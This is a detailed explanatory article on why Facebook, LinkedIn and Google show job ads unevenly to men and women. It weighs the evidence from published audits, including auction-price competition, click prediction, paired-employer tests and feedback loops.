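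The system also uses much longer histories than a list of recent clicks. Xiong and colleagues used sequences of 500 to 5,000 actions per user. A large model condenses this history into an embedding ahead of time. When an ad slot becomes free, a faster model combines the embedding with recent behaviour and the details of each ad. This approach raised conversions on Facebook's Feed and Reels by 4.3%. Meta has found that a mixture of views, clicks and conversions gives better predictions than one type of action alone, and that accuracy keeps rising as it adds computing power.

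LinkedIn's model, CADET, predicts clicks on sponsored posts in the home feed. It uses the same type of neural network as chatbots. Its input is a user's profile, followed by the ads the user saw and how the user responded to each one. Pardoe and colleagues trained it on about a year of data. In a live test, it raised the click rate by 11% over LinkedIn's previous system and cut the cost per click by nearly as much.

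Google has published less about how it predicts clicks. It announced in 2026 that its Gemini models underpin its ad tools, but that does not explain how it decides which user sees which ad. Its engineers described their click models more fully in *On the Factory Floor* (2022).

Longer histories and better models could help the trained mechanic by distinguishing her from other women. They could also pick up more proxies for gender and bring predictions closer to each group's past behaviour. Meta's and LinkedIn's reported results for GEM and CADET cover all users together, so it is unclear from them which effect is stronger.

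It is also unclear how much of this applies to job ads. Meta wrote in 2023 that it was working to remove two kinds of model input for job ads shown in the United States and Canada. One kind used characteristics such as gender from people's profiles, and the other had names suggesting that it identified such characteristics. Removing both would still leave many behavioural proxies for gender. In its description of GEM, Meta does not explain how the model handles job ads.

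Advertisers get only partial information about who sees their ads. Facebook reports an ad's results by age and gender. When Imana and colleagues tested LinkedIn in 2021, it reported results by location, job title, industry and company, but not by gender. Google sorts users into male, female and unknown. *Into the Unknown* notes that advertising platforms do not publish how accurate their demographic labels are.

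Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, an outside firm checks the delivery of Meta's housing ads, but it has no privileged access to Meta's internal data. As Imana and colleagues explain, Meta sends the firm figures every four months on how many impressions each demographic group received and could have received. The figures do not include the estimated action rates that helped determine who saw each ad.

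## How price competition can keep an ad from women

The garage example assumed that rival advertisers value men and women equally. If shops instead pay more to reach women than to reach men, an employer who values both equally will lose more of the auctions for women. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls this a competitive spillover, in which an advertiser who targets only women raises the price of reaching them for one who targets everyone.

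Suppose a job ad is worth 3.8 cents in every auction, whoever the user is. The best rival ad is worth an average of 3.6 cents in auctions for men and 4.0 cents in auctions for women, with a standard deviation of 0.4 cents for both. The job ad wins 69% of auctions for men and 31% of auctions for women. If equal numbers of men and women are online, 69% of the ad's viewers are men, even though the platform predicts the same response from everyone. In the next table, only the job ad's value changes.

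| Value of the job ad | Auctions won for men | Auctions won for women | Men among viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 cents | 31% | 7% | 82% |
| 3.8 cents | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| 4.2 cents | 93% | 69% | 57% |
| 4.8 cents | over 99% | 98% | 51% |

As in the garage example, a higher bid reduces the skew and a lower one increases it. *Bidding Strategies for Proportional Representation in Advertisement Campaigns* (2023) reports the same pattern in simulations where a click from a woman cost 10% more than a click from a man. With equal bids, the ads went mostly to men, especially at low budgets.

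### A careers ad in 191 countries

The main evidence that prices can do this comes from a field test by Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?* They worked with a small website about careers in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Its Facebook ad showed the words "Information about STEM careers" and a picture representing those fields. The website ran a separate campaign in each of 191 countries, open to men and women aged 18 and over.

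At first, the website bid at most 20 cents per click in every country. At the end of each day, it paused any campaign that had passed 5,000 viewers. In 29 countries, mostly wealthy ones, the ad had not reached 5,000 people after a week, so the website raised its maximum bid, though never above 60 cents.

In total, Facebook showed the ad about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women, or 28% more often to men.

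| Age | Showings to men | Showings to women | Extra showings to men | Men's click rate | Women's click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 15% | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 34% | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 45% | 0.12% | 0.17% |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 37% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 19% | 0.15% | 0.21% |
| 65 and over | 192,317 | 153,470 | 25% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

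The gap in reach was larger still, because women who saw the ad tended to see it more times than men did. For the average age group in the average country, the ad reached 228 fewer women than men. Groups of a single gender averaged 616 viewers, so the ad reached roughly 45% more men than women.

### Were women less interested, or less often online?

Women who saw the ad clicked more often than men in every age group. Averaged across the campaigns, the click rates were 0.167% for women and 0.131% for men. Lower predicted engagement among women is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

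This comparison includes only people Facebook chose to show the ad to. If the ad had to beat stronger competing ads to reach women, the women who saw it may have been unusually interested, and women in general may have been no more interested than men. A survey suggests that interest was about equal. Lambrecht and Tucker asked 75 men and 77 women in the United States how likely they would be to click, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.05 for men and 2.11 for women. It therefore seems unlikely that Facebook correctly predicted much lower interest among women. Facebook may still have predicted this wrongly, and Lambrecht and Tucker could not rule that out because they had no access to its predictions.

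They also considered whether Facebook was trying to collect the same number of clicks from every group, which would mean showing the ad less to people who click more. They had no evidence of such a rule and dismissed the idea because the number of clicks varied widely between age groups. But within each age group, men and women clicked a similar number of times, with totals of 3,570 for men and 3,507 for women. Facebook could therefore still have been balancing clicks between men and women.

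A shortage of women on Facebook does not explain the skew in the United States, where women made up 54% of users and Facebook's planning tool counted 33 million women and 26 million men with an interest in science or engineering. Worldwide, women were 59% of active users but only 44% of profiles. Men held the other 56% of profiles and received 56% of the ad's impressions. Measured against profiles, the ad had no skew by impressions and a skew of about 3 percentage points by reach. Neither worldwide figure is a good baseline, because the test gave small countries nearly as much weight as large ones. The number of men and women online in each country would have been better.

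### Had Facebook learned local prejudice?

Lambrecht and Tucker tested whether Facebook's system might have learned from local behaviour to associate science careers with men. If it had, the gap should be wider in countries where women have fewer opportunities. They used World Bank data to divide the countries into two groups by women's participation in the labour force, then by female primary education, female secondary education and an index of gender equality. They also divided them by the size of their economies. The gap in reach did not differ significantly between the groups in any of these divisions. The gap in impressions differed in two, but in opposite directions: it was wider where more women worked, and narrower where more girls went to secondary school.

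This is reasonable evidence that local prejudice was not the main cause, but the test was crude. The equality index covered only 42 countries, and Lambrecht and Tucker treated a country with missing data as if it had scored low. A comparison between countries also cannot detect a stereotype that Facebook's models applied everywhere.

### Why they settled on price

The average prices an advertiser pays can understate how much more rivals bid for women, because they cover only the auctions its ad won. In the example at the start of this section, rivals value women 11% more than men. If the winner pays just enough to beat the best rival, the advertiser would pay an average of 3.4 cents to reach a man and 3.5 cents to reach a woman, a gap of only about 4%. The nearly equal prices the website paid per click, on average 12.086 cents for men and 12.087 cents for women, are therefore weaker evidence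 against an explanation based on competition than they seem.

Lambrecht and Tucker therefore collected the bids that Facebook suggested to advertisers who wanted to reach each group. The suggested bids averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men. Their estimates imply a premium of about 12 cents for women aged 25 to 34 and 10 cents for those aged 35 to 44, but only about 1 cent for those aged 18 to 24. Women aged 25 to 44 also missed the most showings relative to men. At other ages, the premium does not match the gap in showings well. The estimated premium for women aged 45 to 54 was only about 3 cents, yet men that age saw the ad 37% more often. The estimates for individual age groups are also imprecise.

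The website's initial bid limit of 20 cents was less than half the average suggested bid. In the worked example, an ad with a bid this far below its rivals' gets the most skewed audience.

Other advertisers had a plausible reason to pay more to reach women. Lambrecht and Tucker cite an estimate that women control $4.3 trillion of the $5.9 trillion that US consumers spend. They also had data from an online retailer that ran identical campaigns for men and women. Women who clicked were more likely than men to add something to their cart, and the difference was largest among younger people.

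If the explanation is right, the ad reached fewer women because shops valued them highly as customers. This could happen without anyone involved believing that science is for men, and without Facebook's models learning that stereotype from people. Lambrecht and Tucker say that publishing Facebook's code would not have exposed the problem, because it would have shown only an attempt to keep advertisers' costs down. To correct the imbalance, they tried running separate campaigns for men and women, but Facebook rejected the ads because its rules did not allow job ads to exclude either gender.

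They call their evidence on competitors' bids "suggestive rather than conclusive". That is fair, because they tested a single ad and could not observe the auctions.

### The same ad on other platforms

Lambrecht and Tucker ran similar ads in the United States on Instagram, Twitter and Google's network for ads on other websites. Men saw more of the ads on all three. The costs in the table are calculated from the spending and clicks that the platforms reported.

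| Platform | Showings to men | Showings to women | Cost of 1,000 showings to men | Cost of 1,000 showings to women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 38,000 | 26,817 | about $1.80 | about $3.40 |
| Instagram | 9,595 | 1,560 | about $5.60 | about $4.70 |
| Twitter | 66,243 | 52,363 | about $0.71 | about $0.59 |

On Google, as on Facebook, women clicked more often than men (1.71% against 0.97%), and showing them the ad cost more. On Instagram, a click from a woman cost more than one from a man ($1.74 against $0.95), but women clicked less than half as often, so predicted engagement could explain much of the skew. On both Instagram and Twitter, showing the ad to a woman cost less than showing it to a man. This does not disprove the price explanation, because these costs leave out the auctions that the ad lost. But the tests are better evidence that the skew towards men was widespread than that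 prices caused it.

### What happens when the budget grows

If women cost more to reach, an ad with a small budget should reach mostly men, and one with a larger budget should reach more women. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues tested this on Facebook in *Discrimination through optimization*. They ran several copies of the same ad at each of six daily budgets ($1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50) and changed nothing else.

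Men made up over 55% of the people reached at the lowest budgets and under 45% at the highest. The correlation between the budget and the share of men was −0.88 when the ad was open to all US users and −0.73 in the random phone-number audiences. A correlation of −1 would mean that the share of men fell in a perfectly straight line as the budget rose. By Lambrecht and Tucker's figures, 46% of US Facebook users were men, so the largest budgets reached an audience close to the user base. In the worked example, the share of men also falls as the ad's value rises.

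This is stronger evidence than the STEM test because only one thing changed and the researchers controlled it. Still, it does not completely isolate the effect of prices. If Facebook expected slightly more clicks from men on this ad, a small budget would also go to men first, as it did for the garage. Repeating the test with an ad that appeals more to women would help separate the effect of prices from that of expected clicks.

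### Fair advertisers, unfair result

In these cases, women can lose out even if every advertiser treats everyone fairly. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that this can happen whenever different kinds of ads compete for the same space.

The standard used here is individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for a particular purpose have similar chances of an outcome. In symbols, |p − q| ≤ D, where p and q are two people's chances and D measures how different they are for that purpose. If two people are equally qualified for an advertised job, D is 0, so they must have equal chances of seeing the ad.

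Suppose a man and a woman are equally qualified, and an employer bids for each of them 80% of the time. A shop selling household goods bids for the woman 60% of the time and for the man 20% of the time, which is fair by the shop's own standard if she is much more likely to buy. If the shop always outbids the employer, the woman sees the job ad only when the employer bids and the shop doesn't, so her chance is 80% × 40%, or 32%. The man's chance is 80% × 80%, or 64%, which is twice hers even though the employer treats them identically.

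Dwork and Ilvento proved that, for any two purposes for which some people differ from others, there are always ways for two advertisers to be fair separately but unfair together, whatever rule decides between them when both want the same person. A different kind of auction would therefore not remove the risk. The theorem does not establish how common such cases are, but Dwork and Ilvento cite the STEM field test, among other work, as evidence that they occur in practice.

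They also propose a solution in which the platform picks an advertiser at random, with the same odds for every user, and only then checks whether that advertiser wants to reach that user. With even odds, the man and the woman above would each see the job ad 40% of the time. The drawback is that more ad space goes unused. The woman would see neither ad 30% of the time, up from 8%.

Bidding more for women is a less reliable solution. If household advertisers bid most for new mothers, an employer who raises its bids for all women will win more auctions for women without young children but still lose the auctions for new mothers. The ad's audience could then be half women but include hardly any new mothers, which a count by gender would not show.

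### What women cost to reach now

Lambrecht and Tucker's price data date from 2016. For *Online advertisement in a pink-colored market*, Mehrjoo, Cuevas and Cuevas (2024) collected Facebook's forecasts of how many showings or clicks a given budget would buy. They collected these between November 2022 and January 2023 for men and women in 187 countries and 40 territories, for audiences defined by 10,000 interests. Showing an ad to women cost more than showing it to men in 79% of cases, with a median premium of 19%. The paper also gives overall medians of 14% and 30%, so the 19% is only a rough guide. For career-related interests, the premium was 14%.

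The price per click was almost the same for men and women, with a median only 1.2% higher for women, and Mehrjoo and colleagues infer that women click more often. If women click an ad more than men do, its higher estimated action rate raises its total value in auctions for women, which partly offsets the higher price of reaching them. An ad that appeals equally to both doesn't get this advantage. The STEM ad should have had some advantage because women clicked it at a higher rate, so either rivals' bids outweighed it or Facebook's model failed to predict those clicks.

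Another finding fits the price explanation less well. The premium for showing ads to women was 31% in the most developed countries and 5% in the least developed. If prices caused the skew in the STEM test, the skew should have been larger in rich countries, but Lambrecht and Tucker found no such difference. The higher bids in 29 mostly wealthy countries may have hidden the difference, or the pattern of prices may have changed since 2016.

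The most recent evidence comes from Google Search. *Into the Unknown* reports an experiment from early 2025 that ran a government agency's ads for small-business support in separate campaigns for men and women. In the campaigns that aimed for clicks, spending was split almost exactly evenly between men and women, but 52% of the showings went to men. This implies that a showing to a woman cost about 10% more than one to a man.

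On US television, advertisers pay more to reach men than women, according to Gentzkow, Shapiro and colleagues (2024) in *Pricing Power in Advertising Markets*. They argue that advertisers pay most for people who are hard to reach elsewhere, and men watch less television. On Facebook, the oldest users were the most expensive to reach, and they use social media least. By the same logic, women's heavier use of Facebook should make them cheaper to reach there, so any premium for women would need another cause, such as their spending.

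### Price beside content

In *Discrimination through optimization*, changing the budget moved the share of men by a little over 10 percentage points. The ad's content mattered far more, with a gap of more than 65 points between the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads, which had equal budgets. The share of men ranged from about 15% to about 90% across the study's 11 job ads, which faced the same rivals because they ran at the same time, to the same audience and with the same budget. Price competition alone cannot explain such large differences. If women cost more to reach, it also cannot explain why some of the ads went mostly to women.

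A shift of 10 points is still substantial. For an ad that reaches 10,000 people, it means 1,000 fewer women. A paired-ad audit would miss most of this effect, because competition for women affects both ads.

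## Whether job ads follow the existing workforce

Some job ads go mostly to men and others mostly to women, a pattern that predictions learned from past responses could explain but price competition cannot. A platform that relies on such predictions may show ads for a job mainly to the gender that already holds most of those jobs, and so reproduce the workforce's existing gender split.

*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2015) found that the gender of a Google account affected how many ads for high-paying jobs it received, with female accounts receiving fewer. As Imana and colleagues point out, the study's design could not separate the role of Google's algorithm from competition between advertisers and the activity of users. The advertiser might have targeted men, shops might have outbid it to reach women, or Google might have predicted that women would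 be less interested. The ads an account receives do not show which of these happened.

Later researchers bought the ads themselves, so they knew what the advertiser had asked for. They also ran several ads at once, which let them compare ads under the same conditions.

### Eleven jobs, one audience

For *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues advertised eleven jobs on Facebook: lumberjack, taxi driver, janitor, supermarket clerk, restaurant cashier, secretary, nurse, doctor, lawyer, preschool teacher and artificial intelligence developer. The ads for each job had their own headline and text and linked to the matching category on a real job site. The researchers made five versions of each ad, picturing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or a scene with no people. All the ads ran for 24 hours with the same target audience, budget and bidding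 strategy, and were optimised for clicks.

The five lumber ads together reached an audience that was 90% men. The audience was 85% women for the supermarket cashier ads and over 65% women for the janitor ads.

Heavy bidding by shops to reach women would have reduced the number of women who saw each of the eleven job ads, so competition alone would have skewed every audience in roughly the same way. But women made up 10% of the audience for one job and 85% for another, so Facebook's system must have treated the ads differently because of their content. Competition could still have widened the gap, since an ad that Facebook expects women to ignore will lose more auctions where rivals bid high.

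Most of these results match the usual division of work between men and women, but the janitor ads went mostly to women, even though more men than women work as janitors in the United States. Perhaps Facebook's models associated the ads with housekeeping, which is mostly done by women, though the experiment did not test this. A model that learns from clicks on pictures and words will not necessarily reproduce employment statistics exactly.

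The researchers changed the picture, text and link from one job to the next, so they could not say which of these caused the differences. They also caution that other lumberjack ads might reach a different audience. Facebook could also argue that fewer women than men are qualified for logging work, so an ad shown to qualified people would go mostly to men. Comparing lumberjack ads with cashier ads cannot rule this out.

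### Two employers, similar jobs

Imana and colleagues designed their 2021 audit to address this defence. They compared ads for similar jobs at two employers, one of which had a higher share of women in its workforce. Someone qualified to deliver pizzas is presumably qualified to deliver groceries, so if the grocery ad reaches more women, the platform must be responding to something about the ads other than the qualifications required.

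| Job | Employer or trade with more men | Employer or trade with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's, where 98% of drivers are men | Instacart, where over 50% of drivers are women |
| Software engineer | Nvidia, where perhaps 14% of technical staff are women | Netflix, where 35% of technical staff are women |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (women hold 17.9% of these jobs at car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (women hold 62% of these jobs at jewellery shops) |

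Some of these workforce figures are rough. The Domino's figure comes from a report on pay at British stores, although the advertised job was in North Carolina, and the sales figures are for the two trades rather than the two companies. But the test depends only on which employer in each pair has the larger share of women, and that is fairly clear.

The ads linked to real vacancies. The driving and sales jobs were in North Carolina, where the audience lived, and the engineering jobs were around San Francisco. To avoid adding a skew of their own, the researchers used neutral wording and showed only a company's logo or a picture of its office. On Facebook, most of the text came from the real job descriptions, which might have contained words that appeal more to one gender, so the researchers also ran the engineering ads with generic headlines. They got similar results.

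The researchers ran the two ads in each pair at the same time and targeted the same people with both. They ran ads for different kinds of jobs at different times so that the pairs would not compete. Each pair ran on Facebook and LinkedIn to three audiences, which made nine comparisons on each platform. All the ads ran in February 2021 with a conversion objective.

### Using counties to infer gender

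LinkedIn reported viewers' counties but not their gender, so the researchers built audiences in which county revealed gender. North Carolina's voter records list each voter's name, gender and county. The researchers split the state's counties in half, then uploaded lists of only men from the first half and only women from the second. If LinkedIn reported that an ad was shown in a county from the first half, the viewer should have been a man.

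If an ad does better in one half of the state for some local reason, the result will look like a gender skew. To guard against this, the researchers made further audiences with the halves swapped, taking women from the counties that had supplied men and men from those that had supplied women. A local effect would then reverse the apparent skew, while a true gender skew would stay the same.

LinkedIn also hides the location when an ad has two or fewer viewers in a county. In the audience for which the paper gives full counts, this left between 31% and 44% of showings without a known gender. The researchers thought this would not distort the results much because they assumed that men and women are spread evenly across counties.

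### Separating a skew from chance

Two identical ads will rarely reach exactly the same share of women. To judge whether a gap was larger than chance would produce, Imana and colleagues used a standard test for comparing two proportions:

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the shares of the two ads' showings that went to women, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of showings, and s is the share for both ads combined. The top of the fraction is the gap between the two ads' shares, and the bottom is the typical size of a gap due to chance. If the platform treated the ads alike, Z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. The researchers called results outside that range statistically significant.

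On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a statistically significant gender skew in the same direction as the existing workforce. The Instacart ad reached a higher share of women than the Domino's ad, the Netflix ad a higher share than the Nvidia ad, and the jeweller's ad a higher share than the car dealership's. For the sales ads, the Z-statistic was at least 11 in every comparison.

A Z of 11 makes chance an implausible explanation, but it doesn't necessarily mean the gap was huge, because Z also grows with the number of showings. If the overall audience was evenly split, a Z of 11 would mean a gap of about 14 percentage points with 3,000 showings per ad, or about 8 points with 10,000.

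The test also assumes that each showing went to a different person. If some people saw an ad repeatedly, the test overstates how certain the result is, and only the platform knows how often that happened. But even if each viewer had seen the ad five times, a Z of 11 would fall only to about 4.9, so Facebook's result holds up despite this problem.

### A smaller skew when the employer asks for reach

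Facebook could still have blamed the employer for asking for likely applicants. Imana and colleagues therefore repeated the Facebook tests with the reach objective.

The gaps shrank for all three kinds of job, but they remained significant in all three comparisons for engineers, two of the three for drivers and two of the three for sales associates. Asking for applicants therefore seems to add to the skew without being its only source. This fits the invisible-image test of 2019, where pictures affected who saw an ad even though the advertiser had asked only for reach.

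### How much LinkedIn's result rules out

On LinkedIn, eight of the nine comparisons showed no significant skew. The counts from one of the three audiences show why this is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it sounds. The percentages and Z values below are calculated only from showings to people whose gender the researchers could infer. A positive gap means that women made up a larger share of the audience reached by the ad for the employer or trade with more women.

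| Job | Women, employer with more men | Women, employer with more women | Gap | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 233 of 474 (49.2%) | 232 of 426 (54.5%) | 5.3 points | 1.59 |
| Engineer | 258 of 490 (52.7%) | 272 of 512 (53.1%) | 0.5 points | 0.15 |
| Sales associate | 160 of 305 (52.5%) | 166 of 358 (46.4%) | −6.1 points | −1.56 |

For the driver ads, 465 of the 900 showings to people of known gender went to women, so s is 0.517. The denominator is 0.0334, so chance alone would typically produce a gap of 3.3 points. The actual gap of 5.3 points is 1.59 times as large, which is below the 1.96 needed for significance. LinkedIn may therefore have treated the two ads alike.

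But the data don't rule out a gap of five points either. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 1 point in the opposite direction to about 12 points in the expected one. With this many showings, the observed gap had to be at least 6.5 points to count as significant. LinkedIn did not report the county for some of the 1,563 showings. If it had, and the shares of women had stayed the same, Z would have been 2.10 and the result would have been significant.

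The county method could also have understated a skew. The researchers gave LinkedIn only first and last names, so LinkedIn might have matched a man on the list to a member with the same name in a county meant to contain only women. The test would then count that member as a woman. If this happened to a tenth of the men and the reverse happened to a tenth of the women, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8.

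Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, later showed that this is a general problem. When auditors have to infer who belongs to which group, their mistakes mix the groups together and make a skew look smaller. In simulated ads, auditors who ignored these mistakes could miss a real skew, especially when the skew was small or the ad had few viewers. The researchers propose estimating the error rate of the inference and correcting for it.

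The one significant LinkedIn result came from the sales ads, and the paper contradicts itself about it. Imana and colleagues describe the skew as the opposite of what they expected, but add in brackets that more women saw the jeweller's ad, which is what they had expected. In the table above, relatively more women saw the car dealership's ad, which might suggest that the mistake is in the brackets. But that result came from a different audience, in which the researchers had swapped the counties, so a local effect could have skewed the two results in opposite directions.

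In either case, the result is weak evidence of a skew. The highest Z among the LinkedIn sales ads was 2.15, just past the significance threshold, and it would fall below that if viewers had seen the ads an average of 1.25 times each. With nine independent comparisons, there is also a 37% chance that at least one will be significant by luck. LinkedIn seems to have shown no consistent skew, and probably none as large as a typical gap between occupations on Facebook, but a skew of several points could have gone unnoticed.

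### Similar requirements and equal qualification

The paired ads show that Facebook's delivery can follow the existing workforce of an employer or trade even when two jobs have similar requirements. It is harder to say whether men and women were equally qualified for the two jobs. The method requires only that people qualified for one job are also qualified for the other, so it can be used even though most North Carolina voters could not work as software engineers at either company.

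The comparison is most convincing for drivers, because almost anyone who can do one of the jobs can do the other. It is less certain for engineers, because Nvidia designs computer chips and Netflix runs a streaming service. Two vacancies with the same title may therefore require different programming experience, and men and women may not have each kind in equal numbers.

The two sales jobs are probably the weakest pair. Neither may formally require experience in the trade, but someone who has sold jewellery for ten years is likely to be a better candidate at a jewellery shop than at a car dealership. Women hold 62% of sales jobs in jewellery and 18% in cars, so the gender mix of experienced candidates will differ in much the same way. A platform that favoured experienced candidates would then produce a skew that an employer might find useful.

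LinkedIn's results provide some evidence against this explanation. LinkedIn has far more information than Facebook about its members' jobs, education and experience. If differences in qualifications caused the skew, LinkedIn should show it at least as clearly, but only Facebook's skew was consistent. The comparison is imperfect because the tests on LinkedIn had fewer ad showings and its users differ from Facebook's. Still, this comparison and the driver ads together make it unlikely that qualifications explain the whole skew.

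The audit does not control for interest. A woman may be able to do both driving jobs but prefer the one with more convenient hours, and a model that predicts clicks could learn that preference correctly. When The Intercept (2021) asked Facebook about the findings, a spokesperson said that its system considers many signals to show people the ads that will interest them most. The company did not argue that women were less qualified. The Intercept noted that the researchers' method could not explain why the skew occurred. Like other outside tests, the method cannot distinguish an accurate prediction of interest from a mistaken one.

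Three pairs are also a small sample. The researchers had trouble finding employers with both suitable vacancies and published workforce figures, and the audit cost nearly $5,000 and took several months. They suggest that platforms could publish more delivery data or give auditors a discount.

### Six jobs in five European countries

Tests in Europe compared different occupations, as Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues had, but did not try to control for qualifications. In 2020, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based research and advocacy group, advertised six jobs on Facebook and Google in Germany, Poland, France, Spain and Switzerland. The jobs were machine learning developer, truck driver, hairdresser, child care worker, legal counsel and nurse. Each ad had a picture related to the job and linked to vacancies on the job site Indeed.

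In Germany, Facebook showed the truck driver ad to 4,864 men and 386 women, so 93% of viewers were men. The child care ad, which ran at the same time, went to 258 men and 6,456 women, so 96% were women. As in the American study, competition alone cannot explain the gap.

The wording of the ads probably had little effect on the skew. All six ads used the masculine form of the job title, which in languages such as German can refer to a man or to people in general, and the child care ad still went almost entirely to women. In a second test in France, AlgorithmWatch tried a gender-inclusive and a feminine form of "truck driver", then replaced the picture of a truck with one of a country road or cosmetics. It concluded that Facebook relied mostly on the pictures. This agrees with the American experiments on images, but it means that part of the skew in the main test may come from the pictures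 AlgorithmWatch chose.

Google's results were less clear. The shares of women for the six jobs never differed by more than 20 percentage points, and the differences had no consistent pattern. In Germany, the truck driver ad reached the highest share of women. But AlgorithmWatch had to set its own maximum price per click on Google, while Facebook chose its bids automatically, so the test does not show that Google's predictions are less gendered than Facebook's.

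Both sets of results also have gaps. Facebook suspended all the Spanish ads after a few hours because it classed them as a get-rich-quick scheme, and two of the Polish ads because it judged them political. Google suspended AlgorithmWatch's account a few days after the group sent it questions. Google alleged that the group had circumvented its systems, which AlgorithmWatch denies.

### Global Witness's tests

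Besides the mechanic ad described earlier, Global Witness advertised three other jobs in the United Kingdom in 2021, and it later repeated the exercise abroad. Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook’s sexist algorithm* (2023) explains that the later ads also asked Facebook to show them to people likely to click. Viewers only had to be adults who lived in the country or had recently been there. The French and Dutch ads ran over two-day periods between February and April 2023, according to Duffy and Dotto's CNN report, *Facebook faces new allegations of gender discrimination* (2023).

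The table combines the British results with later ones from CNN's report and a Global Witness statement republished by the news site Ekklesia. Where the source gives only the share of men, the share of women is the remainder. The six countries are France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom.

| Job | Women among viewers, UK, 2021 | Women among viewers, later tests |
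|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 4% | 9% across six countries |
| Nursery nurse or preschool teacher | 95% | 79% across six countries |
| Pilot | 25% | 25% in France, 45% in South Africa |
| Psychologist | 77% | 88% in France, 39% in India |
| Receptionist | not reported | 97% in the Netherlands |
| Chef | not reported | 21% in the Netherlands |

Women made up 39% of the psychologist ad's viewers in India, which may be higher than their share of Facebook's users there, since men greatly outnumber women among those users. If so, the ad was skewed towards women in India too, even though most of its viewers were men. The same imbalance could partly explain the lower figure for preschool teachers across the six countries. Comparing two ads within India would avoid this problem, since both would draw on the same users.

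The South African pilot ad is harder to explain by the existing workforce, because it reached nearly equal numbers of men and women although most pilots are men. Global Witness also ran ads in Indonesia but could not analyse them properly, because Facebook did not know the gender of many viewers.

These tests found large skews in more than one country and more than one year. They do not show how typical such skews are, because Global Witness chose jobs that people have long associated with one gender. They also do not control for qualifications or interest. More women than men may have trained as psychologists in France, and more women may want to work in a nursery. Measuring how closely the ads followed the workforce would also require each occupation's gender split in each country. According to the Dutch law firm Prakken d'Oliveira, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights nevertheless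 considered the research enough to presume indirect discrimination.

Meta responded to the 2023 tests by pointing to its ban on gender targeting, which Global Witness had not used.

### What recent audits have measured

The main evidence on job ads is several years old. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, cites studies from 2015, 2019 and 2021 in its summary of the research on job advertising.

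This is a particular problem for Meta, which began applying its Variance Reduction System to job ads in the United States in 2023. The system adjusts bids to bring an ad's audience closer to the gender and estimated racial make-up of the people eligible to see it. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues ran their ads before this change, as did Imana and colleagues in 2021, so their figures may overstate the skew of American job ads today.

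The closest recent test is the 2025 study of Meta by Imana and colleagues, which ran ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services with and without the system. Even without it, the gender make-up of the showings was within 5 percentage points of the estimated baseline in 15 of 18 comparisons. This is surprising, because the researchers had picked the hair product and golf ads for their association with women and men. Meta's delivery may have become less gendered since 2019, or these ads may have given its models weaker signals than a job ad for lumberjacks would. None of the ads was for a job, though the researchers labelled the hair product ad as employment to see whether the system would correct its skew, which they measured by race.

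Since Meta made this change, nobody outside the company appears to have published a test of how real job ads in the United States divide between men and women. In Europe, Global Witness's tests from early 2023 seem to be the latest.

The 2021 audit appears to be the only published measurement of gender skew in LinkedIn's job ads. LinkedIn has since adopted new models for predicting clicks, so even a much larger test from 2021 would be weak evidence of how it delivers ads now. The most recent test of job ads on Google appears to be AlgorithmWatch's from 2020, although *Into the Unknown* found that a US state agency's search ads for business support skewed towards men in 2024.

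Recent research on TikTok has looked at other kinds of advertising. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) compared the number of ads that accounts of different ages and genders received. Accounts presented as male received more ads, but gender was not a statistically significant predictor. The accounts signalled gender mainly through their names, which TikTok may ignore, inferring gender from behaviour instead. Men and women could also receive equally many ads but for very different jobs, which a count would not detect. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), which used simulated accounts to study how TikTok advertises to minors, sorted ads by subject, but its categories were beauty, fitness, gaming and "other", with none for jobs.

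## How skewed delivery can feed on its own results

A platform that shows a mechanic ad mostly to men also collects most of its data about that ad from men. If it uses that data to choose later viewers, the early skew can affect who sees the ad next. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from. Such a loop can widen, preserve or correct a skew.

Three feedback loops could affect job ads. One works within a single campaign, one through the training of new models, and one through the labour market.

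### Hours, months and years

The feedback loop within a single ad campaign takes hours or days. The platform shows a new ad to some men and women, records who clicks, and adjusts its predictions for that ad. The ad then wins more auctions for people like those who clicked. If the first few clicks happen to come from men, later showings go to men too. The platform could break this loop by waiting to adjust its predictions until it has enough clicks to rule out luck.

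The platform logs the showings and clicks from current mechanic ads, trains the next version of its model on them, and uses that version to deliver later mechanic ads, including those of other garages. This loop takes days to months. A woman who never saw a mechanic ad adds nothing to the data on how women respond to them. The platform could break the loop by training on showings to randomly chosen users, or by giving extra weight to responses from people who seldom see such ads.

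The training loop also depends on retraining. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) examines a recruiting service whose model recommended 100 candidates for each job. The model's top recommendations became slightly fairer to women and men over 27 months, but feedback through training could not have been the reason, because the service did not retrain the model in that time. The study attributes the improvement to a possible change in the CVs on file.

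The labour-market loop takes years. If fewer women see vacancies for mechanics, fewer may apply, and garages may hire fewer. Other women then know fewer female mechanics, take less interest in the work and click on the ads less often, so the models predict fewer clicks from women. The loop weakens when women enter the trade by another route, such as a training scheme or a garage that recruits through schools. Years of more even delivery might weaken it too.

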